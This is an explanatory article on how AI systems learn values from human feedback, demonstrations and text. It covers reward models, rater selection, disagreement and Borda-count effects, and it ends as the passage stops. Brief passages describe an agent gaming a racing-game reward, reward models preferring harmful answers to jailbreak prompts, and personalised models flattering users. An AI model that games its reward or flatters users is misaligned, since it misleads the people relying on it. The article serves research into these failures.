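# Where learning systems get their values: human feedback, demonstrations and stories

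## What value data is and how a learning system uses it

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make a system act on human values by having it learn them from people's behaviour, their writing or their judgements of its answers. *Value data* is anything in a system's training that carries information about what people want, approve of or think right. All value data records values imperfectly. For example, someone may prefer the longer of two answers because they like its content or because they take length as a sign of effort, and the record of the choice looks the same either way. A *distortion* is a systematic difference between what a source records and the values people take it to express. A system that learns from the source can mistake the distortion for the value.

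The older alternative is to write the values out. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores whatever the system does. Such formulas tend to leave something out. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls an agent that learned to play a racing game called CoastRunners for points. It looped in circles, scored highly and never finished the race. He argues that an objective covering everything people care about is very hard to state, and that if the objective is only almost right, the behavior that scores best can still be disastrous. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, similarly argues that humanity has no user manual for a computer to scan, and that nobody can encode by hand a comprehensive set of values for a domain as complex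 as the real world.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, still includes some rules in its constitution, a written statement of how its model should behave and why. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, clear rules make most sense where errors are so serious that predictability matters most, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The January 2026 version keeps some hard constraints, including a ban on help with bioweapons, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Elsewhere the company prefers to cultivate judgement. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a model has to understand the reasons for a behaviour to apply broad principles in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution, too, shapes the model through training data. Enterprise AI World's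 *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* describes how Claude itself uses the text to generate this data: explanations of the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses.

### People judge, act and write

People produce value data in three ways, one of which is judging a model's answers. A developer pays or invites a person, called a *rater*, to read a prompt with two or more answers and mark the best one. A *preference dataset* is a collection of these prompts, answers and choices.

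People also provide value data through their actions. A *demonstration* is an example of the wanted behaviour for the learner to imitate or interpret, such as a person steering a robot arm through a task. Much informative behaviour isn't meant to teach. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that a person who shoves a robot aside or switches it off in a panic reveals something about what they want from it. A learner can also infer a preference from a pair of shoes lined up by the front door, since somebody made the effort to arrange them.

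People also express values in writing. Instructions and constitutions state them openly, while fiction mostly implies them. Riedl treats protagonists as enacting the values of their culture, in scenes that range from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. A story can describe thoughts and motives that an observer of behaviour never sees, but it leaves out what every reader already knows. A news report of a bank robbery gives the details that made it newsworthy, so a machine that read only such reports would never learn what most bank robberies have in common.

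These three kinds of data overlap. Someone who composes an example answer for a chatbot is both writing and demonstrating. Models now produce all three kinds themselves, as Anthropic's practice shows. Human values still enter this data indirectly, through what the generating model has already learned and the document it works from.

### How training uses the data

A language model's training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Nobody marks passages as good or bad. The model learns how people use words like "honest" and "cruel" just as it learns grammar, because this improves its predictions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts this way, though a model that is familiar with a concept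 won't necessarily act on it.

*Post-training* then shapes behaviour with chosen examples and rewards. In the simplest form, imitation, the model continues to predict text, but the text now consists of demonstrations, so the model becomes more likely to give similar answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses judgements instead. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, raters compare them, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from the comparisons to score any answer. Further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Raters see only a small sample of what the model writes, and the reward model substitutes for them on the rest.

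A comparison contains no score, so the reward model needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives in the form that reward models use. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula reduces to *e*/(*e* + 1), or 2.718/3.718, so the rater should prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Training starts from the raters' actual choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

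The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, and a score on its own does not mean that an answer is good. A 73% split also yields the same gap whether 27 raters in a hundred firmly hold the opposite view or every rater wavers between the two answers, so disagreement about values can't be told apart from carelessness by looking at the scores.

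### Each datum as a choice from a set of options

Judgements, actions and instructions look like quite different evidence. Jeon and colleagues bring them into one frame by treating each as a choice. The learner asks what options the person had and what each option would have meant for the system's behaviour. It then assumes that the person tended to choose the option with the higher reward:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

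Here *C* is the set of options, *c* is the one the person chose, and *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour it leads to. β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Researchers call such a person *Boltzmann-rational*, or noisily rational. With two options and β set to 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again.

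| What the person does | Options the learner assumes | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | The two on show | The chosen one has the higher reward |
| Demonstrates a task | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The demonstration beats the alternatives |
| Switches a robot off | Off, or leaving it alone | Stopping there beats carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | The other instructions available | Behaviour that fits these words is better than what other words would have asked for |
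| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | The behaviour was better or worse than the person expected |

The last row shows why the frame is useful. A system that simply adds up +1s as scores can misinterpret them. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so the same +1 means something different when the trainer expected very little.

The frame also shows how much each kind of data can convey. In one of their examples, a robot must cross a small grid with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal can teach the robot to avoid the rug, but nothing about the goal. A demonstration also counts against the idea that the goal is bad or that dirtying the rug is good, because the person could have avoided the goal or dirtied the rug and did neither. In the environments the three researchers tested, demonstrations were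 the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became better later, for fine adjustment. The drawback of a demonstration is that the learner has to guess what options the person had, because nobody lists them.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give an example of a wrong guess about which options a person considered. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller packet on the shelf that holds more peanuts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper prefers the flashy packet by one point or the dull one by one point. If it assumes that the shopper weighed both packets, the purchase had a 73% chance if the shopper prefers the flashy packet and a 27% chance if the shopper prefers the dull one, so the probability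 it gives to a preference for the flashy packet rises from 50% to 73%. If it assumes that the shopper saw only the flashy packet, the purchase was certain either way, and the probability stays at 50%.

If the shopper does the same thing ten times, the learner with the wrong assumption becomes more than 99.99% sure of a taste that the shopper may not have, while the other learner stays at 50%. More data of the same kind does not correct the error. The purchase record also cannot show which assumption is correct, because it contains no information about the shopper's attention.

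### What people chose, what they would endorse, and what is right

Even if the learner had an accurate model of how the person chose, it could establish only what they chose. People often also want value data to settle what the person would endorse on reflection and what is right.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows that what people choose can differ from what they endorse. In one example, a simulated diner goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model that assumes the diner is noisily rational infers a liking for donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. A model that allows for temptation, in which a nearby treat temporarily outweighs a better meal further on, gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe. That is not much better than even, which seems fair given three observations, but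 it reverses the conclusion. The other example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict this person's smoking correctly without identifying what they value.

Gabriel distinguishes several possible goals for an AI system that people often confuse, including following revealed preferences, informed preferences or values. *Revealed preferences* are the ones a person's behaviour shows. *Informed preferences* are what the person would want if they were rational and well informed. *Values* concern what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. To get from revealed to informed preferences, the learner must correct what it observed using a filter that is not itself an observation. Getting from informed preferences to what is right is harder still, because a rational, fully informed person can want to hurt someone. Gabriel draws on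 the distinction between facts and values to conclude that a system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since people can be mistaken in what they do and believe.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers are good evidence about what users would enjoy but poor evidence about whether, all things considered, the model should generate such stories, because nobody asked the users to weigh the law or the writers' interests.

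### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Those who favour learning from preferences start from the failure of hand-written objectives. Jeon and colleagues treat a reward function that a designer writes down as one more piece of evidence about what people want. In their view, a system should stay uncertain and keep refining its estimate from all the evidence people give, because no one can fix the reward once and for all. Gabriel, who ultimately favours a different approach, grants this one several advantages. The system can get the data it needs, it can react to situations in real time, sensitivity to other people's preferences keeps it from doing things that no one wanted, and welfare economists have studied the method thoroughly. The approach also has a mathematical basis in the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which establishes that if someone's preferences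 obey certain axioms of rationality, a single numerical function can represent them. A system can then maximise that function.

Gabriel objects to treating preferences as authoritative. People want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. A person who has had few opportunities may come to want little, and a system that satisfies that preference helps keep that person deprived.

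Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that preferences are basic. People construct them, often on the spot, from reasons and values. A preference alone shows how someone orders two options but not why, so it is a weak guide to what they would want when a new option appears. Sometimes people have no ordering. In the paper's example, a person may be unable to rank staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty against moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. Giving each option a single score ranks them anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the system should instead follow the standard appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate that standard.

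Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aiming at informed preferences is a partial solution when preferences change because people learn or think harder. It does not help when an addictive or oppressive environment has changed them, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. The problem is worse when the environment is the AI system itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates the preferences it appears to reveal, so a test of whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish respect for people's agency from success in shaping what they want.

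The two camps differ less on data collection than this suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward learning is adequate for narrow tasks where people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also observe that developers using RLHF seldom ask raters what they want, which anyone can check by reading the instructions to raters. Developers ask which answer follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful, so the replies are judgements of *goodness of a kind*, meaning how well something meets a particular standard. This seems correct, and it makes a preference dataset hard to interpret without the exact question raters were asked. Their positive proposal is more open to dispute, because somebody still has to choose the standards, and Gabriel regards the question of who has the right to choose them as one of the two major difficulties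 for any approach built on values.

### Where a distortion enters

The people who produce the data can distort it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters do not notice a certain form of discrimination, a system that learns from their judgments will almost certainly do harm. To see whose views reward models reflect, Elle compared the scores that seven openly available models gave to survey answers with the answers of different demographic groups. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the models tended to match the same groups best, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Elle measured finished models, so the pattern might come from the raters, the pretraining text or both.

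The way someone elicits value data can affect it. People would answer the question about copyrighted stories differently if it asked what the model ought to do, and a +1 depends on what the trainer expected. Even when the wording stays the same, a person may answer differently at another time.

Error can also come from what the learner assumes, as it did with the peanuts. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared, in simulation, a learner that knew how a person was irrational with one that assumed everybody was noisily rational. The wrong assumption harmed the learner's inferences far more than the type of irrationality affected them when the learner knew the type. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a small reward nearby because a much larger one lay beyond the few steps they could foresee. The learner that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the small reward could not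 be much worse than the large one. Behaviour alone cannot reveal such a mistake, because many combinations of goals and habits would explain the same actions. The harm depends on how wrong the assumption is, and in what direction. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a better model of how people choose does give a better estimate of what they want.

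## Choosing whose judgements to collect and how to combine them

A developer building a preference dataset has to decide who will rate the answers, what to ask them, how many people should judge each item and what to do when they disagree. These decisions determine whose values the reward model learns, and some are hard to undo. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, for example, nobody can recover the minority's view later.

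### Whom to ask

Early projects relied on small, screened teams. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *WebGPT* (2021), on a model that looked up answers on the web, reports 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data. With a small team, researchers can train every rater, answer questions and check the work by hand. In both projects the raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but people outside the teams might judge differently.

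Screening candidates with a test can make a team more uniform than it looks, because the researchers decide which answers are correct. If the test items are contested, the test selects people who think like the researchers. Screening does little harm if the items are easy. For *HREF* (2024), researchers tested 50 candidates on ten pairs of answers in which one was plainly better, required nine correct and hired 16 people.

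Experts are worth their higher cost when an answer can be wrong in ways that lay people would miss, as with a proof or a drug dose. Who counts as an expert is much less clear when the question is whether a model should take sides in a political argument. When a prompt raises both kinds of question, as many do, a developer can ask specialists about accuracy and a broader sample of people about the rest.

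The breadth of that sample makes a measurable difference. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers then drew random groups of participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people poorly. Groups of American men tended to pick worse models for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that did slightly better on average across the whole sample than those picked by mixed groups, but suited non-white participants less well.

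No choice of raters would have produced a model that suited everybody. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others. PRISM's sample is also limited to English speakers who do paid online tasks, and it leans towards white, Western and educated people. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, roughly match the census, but most other countries have few participants.

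Some developers replace raters with a language model that simulates a person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by bringing back 530 PRISM participants to compare four models, then giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and asking it to rank the same four conversations. Across the whole group, the simulated rankings tracked the human ones almost perfectly. For individuals, GPT-4o named the person's favourite model 40% of the time, and only 32% when the simulated users had to hold the conversations themselves. Guessing would give 25%, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulation may therefore be good enough to show which model is more popular, but it is a poor way to learn who disagrees with whom.

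Raters' backgrounds might also affect a model when the conversations have nothing to do with values. In a small experiment with PRISM data, researchers tested whether models learn national opinions from such conversations. They took about 600 pairs of answers from each of the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations in which nobody had steered participants towards values or controversy. They trained a separate copy of a small, half-billion-parameter language model on each country's choices, then compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with those given by people in the four countries.

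None of the copies reliably matched opinion in its own country better than opinion in the others. All four came closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion. The American and British copies wrote slightly differently, with more colons in the American text and more question marks in the British. But a classifier used to tell them apart by style averaged only 53% accuracy over five tests, with a range of 46% to 61%.

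This is some evidence against a large effect at that scale, but little evidence about anything else. Six hundred pairs may be too few to shift a model's opinions, whatever the raters' nationality. Only one copy was trained per country, so chance in the training could also produce or hide a difference. Even the finding about style is uncertain, because the researchers checked 22 features and found three reliable differences, when chance alone would produce about one. The result offers little reassurance to a company that trains a large model on hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

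### What to ask and how many people to ask

Raters need to know which standard to apply. For potentially harmful requests, OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders just because the instructions differed.

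Detailed instructions make labels more consistent, and they suit a developer who has already settled on a policy and needs people to apply it. They are a poor way to find out which policy people want, because raters then apply the developer's values instead of expressing their own. Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so a low score could reflect the answer's politics, its tone or a factual mistake. To help separate these, the researchers asked participants beforehand what they wanted from a model in general, and later which qualities had driven their choice. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy mattered. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides.

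PRISM participants rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" instead of just picking the best one. Ratings record how strongly someone prefers an answer, and researchers can turn them into a ranking but can't recover ratings from a ranking. However, using a slider takes more effort and adds noise, and a score of 80 may not mean the same thing to different people.

The next decision is how many people should judge each item. PRISM has one rater per prompt, as does HH, a set of 169,352 comparisons from Anthropic. For a fixed budget, using one rater covers the most prompts, since 40,000 judgements can cover 40,000 prompts once or 10,000 prompts four times. If people mostly agree, covering more prompts is probably the better use of the money.

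The drawback is that a single label cannot show disagreement, and a few labels often miss it. Suppose 70% of a population prefers answer A to answer B and raters are drawn from it at random. Four raters will be unanimous about 25% of the time (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴), so a divided question will often look settled. Ten raters will be unanimous only about 3% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensible compromise, the Community Alignment dataset. Its 3,603 raters made 233,319 comparisons, and 2,582 of the prompts have at least ten raters each. Those prompts show where people divide, while the others, many of which the raters wrote themselves, widen the range of prompts covered.

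### Giving raters a real choice

Even a perfectly representative group of people can express preferences only between the answers they are shown. Developers usually generate these answers by sampling repeatedly from a model, with some randomness in word choice. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment at Meta, found that the resulting answers differ in wording but reflect much the same values.

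Researchers wrote prompts for everyday tasks and selected answers that leaned towards different values. Some answers were religious and traditional, others secular. Some stressed individual self-expression, others economic and physical security. About 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between them, and people in every country disagreed widely. The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' answers in English were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers contained no traditional answer, or none that stressed security.

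Some people who write to a chatbot about a bereavement would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. A religious rater who is shown four secular answers still has to pick one, and the dataset then records a preference for secular comfort.

Asking one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed security from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. More randomness does not reliably help, and neither does sampling from more models, since PRISM already used 21.

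To test whether this affects what a model can learn, the researchers used PRISM prompts to train models to favour each of the four values in turn. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples matched the target value little better than the originals did, while those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70 to 90% of comparisons against the originals. GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so this is evidence about what models can learn from the data, not about whether users would be happier. The method also relies on the model to produce a diverse range of values, so any view the model leaves out will still be missing.

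### Why raters disagree

When several people label the same item, their labels often conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that keep each rater's choice, MultiPref (four raters per pair of answers) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone was close to indifferent. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement.

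| Cause | Example of what divided raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Told to pretend to be a database server, the model describes itself or shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
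| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting physical punishment for pets or listing acceptable forms | 16% | 0% |
| Capability | Calling a garbled sum impossible or trying to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse | Declining or helping to design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
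| Errors | A mistake that some raters miss or mind less | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. When three of the researchers labelled a set of pairs separately, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough, but errors in the answers account for a minority of cases in both datasets. Most of the disagreement comes from people who want different things or who read an unclear request in different but reasonable ways. Some labels reflect no preference at all, and a developer has to test for these separately.

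Different causes of disagreement call for different responses. A developer can rewrite an unclear prompt or have someone check the facts, but there is nothing to correct when people want answers of different lengths. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme that traces disagreement to the data, the task or the rater, and separates random variation from patterns that a model could learn. A developer can look for such patterns only if the dataset includes the individual labels. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their study.

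### How pooled comparisons become a ranking

Most developers pool all the comparisons and train one reward model, which never learns who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model *hidden context*. They proved that a reward model which fits the Bradley-Terry formula to such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. Apart from a rescaling that leaves the order unchanged, the Borda count of an answer *a* is its average win rate:

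$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

*N* is the number of answers, and *p*(*a*,*b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row below gives the share of raters who prefer that row's answer to each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
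| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

In this example, 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, but B has the higher average share of wins because every rater prefers it to C. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these shares put B about 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. This happens because no single set of scores can reproduce all three results, and B's unanimous win over C pulls its score up.

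If the developer drops C, only the comparison between A and B is left, and A wins with a score about 0.41 above B's. Training would then push the language model towards A instead of B, even though no rater has changed their mind about the two. The choice of candidate answers therefore affects which answer wins as well as what raters can express. A sampler that produces many answers like C will favour B.

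B could still be the right answer. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last, so there is a case for B as the answer most people can accept. Which answer does more good overall depends on how much each group cares, and comparisons don't measure that.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information annoys each of the 80% who don't need it by one unit and benefits each of the other 20% by ten units. The average benefit is 1.2 units per student (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but answers that include the information win only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. The researchers also proved that no method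 can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme preferences dominate.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores, so real training only approximates it. The same paper shows that pooling is harmless if disagreement is random noise that affects every answer alike, because ranking by Borda count then gives the same order as ranking by average benefit. The causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest that this condition often doesn't hold, since a dispute about whether to refuse affects some answers far more than others.

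Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the example, those who favour A can help it by falsely ranking B last. If just over a third of them do so, B's average falls below 0.6 and A comes first. Paid contractors probably have little reason to try this, but people who care about an outcome and know their votes will shape a widely used model have more.

### Ways of handling disagreement

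The usual remedy is to take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, A beats both B and C, and the data no longer show that 40% of people rank A last. This is reasonable when the minority has made a mistake, but otherwise the reward model learns to be confident about questions on which people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made the models less confident in general, but they still did not distinguish the pairs on which raters disagreed from the others.

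A second approach is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that everybody finds mediocre and an answer that half the raters love and half hate may have the same average, but the second has a wider range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH, in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The new reward models were given no information that the raters had used two standards, but the conflict still showed up in their scores. In one version, the text of the answers explained only 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half.

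The researchers then tried the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The best of the new models cut this to 13% by using a score near the bottom of each answer's range, so that an answer had to do well by both standards. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points, to 66%. When the same model used its average scores instead of these low ones, it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

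Zhang and colleagues also used every rater's label to train reward models that output a distribution of rewards. These models were better than standard reward models at identifying pairs of responses that divided raters, scoring 0.16 higher on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Knowing that people disagree does not determine what the language model should do. A developer might have it refuse if any group of raters thinks it should, or ask the user what they meant, but must justify that policy with reasons other than the disagreement itself.

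A third approach is to train separate models for groups or individuals instead of looking for one answer. This suits differences in taste, since giving one user short answers doesn't affect anyone else. It works less well for dangerous requests, where the person asking is not the only one affected. The developer also has to define the groups, and demographic categories appear to predict individual preferences poorly. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had participants chat with several models without knowing which was which. A model that knew the participant's age, gender and similar details scored 52 out of 100 on average, while one that had learned from the person's own past ratings scored 65. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models that relied on a written profile gave shorter answers, and participants liked longer ones.

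After a single answer, participants picked the individually tuned model in 32% of trials and a model tuned on all PRISM participants' pooled choices in 28.5%. After a full conversation, they rated the individual model less than two points higher out of 100. Most of the gain over an untuned model therefore came from learning from a varied group of people. The median PRISM participant had supplied only six conversations, so more data per person might widen the gap between the two tuned models. Both flattered users more than the untuned model did, which suggests that some of what they learned was a fault in the ratings, and personalisation would then tailor that fault to each user.

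### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask people which principles a model should follow, as Anthropic and its collaborators did for a Claude model's constitution in Collective Constitutional AI. *C3AI* (2025) describes the process. Members of the public proposed statements about how an AI should behave and voted on them. The researchers selected statements by their votes, grouped and reworded them by hand into principles, and trained a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

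Principles are easier to read and debate than thousands of separate choices. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process amounts to majority rule, because the statements that most participants choose govern everyone. Rewording the statements also gives the researchers influence. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the four people who led the project turned the public's statements into principles themselves. It is also uncertain how closely a model follows any particular principle in its constitution, a question that *C3AI* says nobody had yet investigated.

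For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. Three of the answers represented different opinions and the fourth came from GPT-4o, a design much like Community Alignment's. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, and looked for differences between the two sets of rankings.

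People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec.

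Researchers and a model drafted changes to the Spec where the gaps were largest. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the drafts reflected what they had meant. It also focused on preferences the participants shared and left their disagreements for later work. The process was therefore a consultation in which OpenAI made the decisions. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such methods.

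Participants in OpenAI's exercise judged each example in isolation, so they might, for instance, say whether a model should write erotica without having to weigh children's safety. *Deliberation*, in which people hear each other's reasons before they decide, is meant to fix this, and OpenAI says the exercise needs more time for it. Kirk and colleagues warn in the PRISM paper that groups who deliberate may reach different conclusions from people who answer individually. Deliberation brings the data closer to what people would endorse on reflection, and it can produce a compromise that was not among the options. But it is slow, and a confident speaker can sway a group without having better reasons. A developer who uses deliberation should record participants' views before and after the discussion so that others can see what changed.

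## Checking that raters' answers express stable preferences

Every method of combining judgements described so far assumes that raters prefer the answers they pick. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often untrue for questions about values. Rating tasks require a response, so people give one even when they have no view. The researchers think developers should find out which responses express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

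Their argument is based on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. This would explain why someone can choose A over B and then give B the higher score, and why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different decisions.

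### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, where participants scored replies out of 100 and some happened to score the same reply to the same message more than once.

| Type | Example | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 | Large changes on repeats, with nothing in the content to explain them | Exclude it or give it less weight |
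| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54 | Scores change with wording or context, and several ways of judging are reasonable | Ask about specific qualities, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | A reply that just repeats the user's question gets 47 and 1 | Scores that make no sense, such as a decent mark for an obvious failure | Fix the instructions or screen the raters |
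| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person gets 63 and 85 | Scores stay similar across time and wording, or move moderately on a contested question | Train on it, and preserve real disagreement |

The researchers found 44 pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points even though the message, reply and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These counts depend heavily on how the researchers read the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about them. They looked only at scores that had changed, so the counts don't measure how common each type is.

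Raters may have had good reasons for some of the changes. The researchers matched the message and the reply, but not the rest of the conversation or the other answers on the screen. "You're welcome" might deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad, and a plain greeting might look worse beside a warmer one.

### How to run the checks

A developer can build four checks into ordinary rating work.

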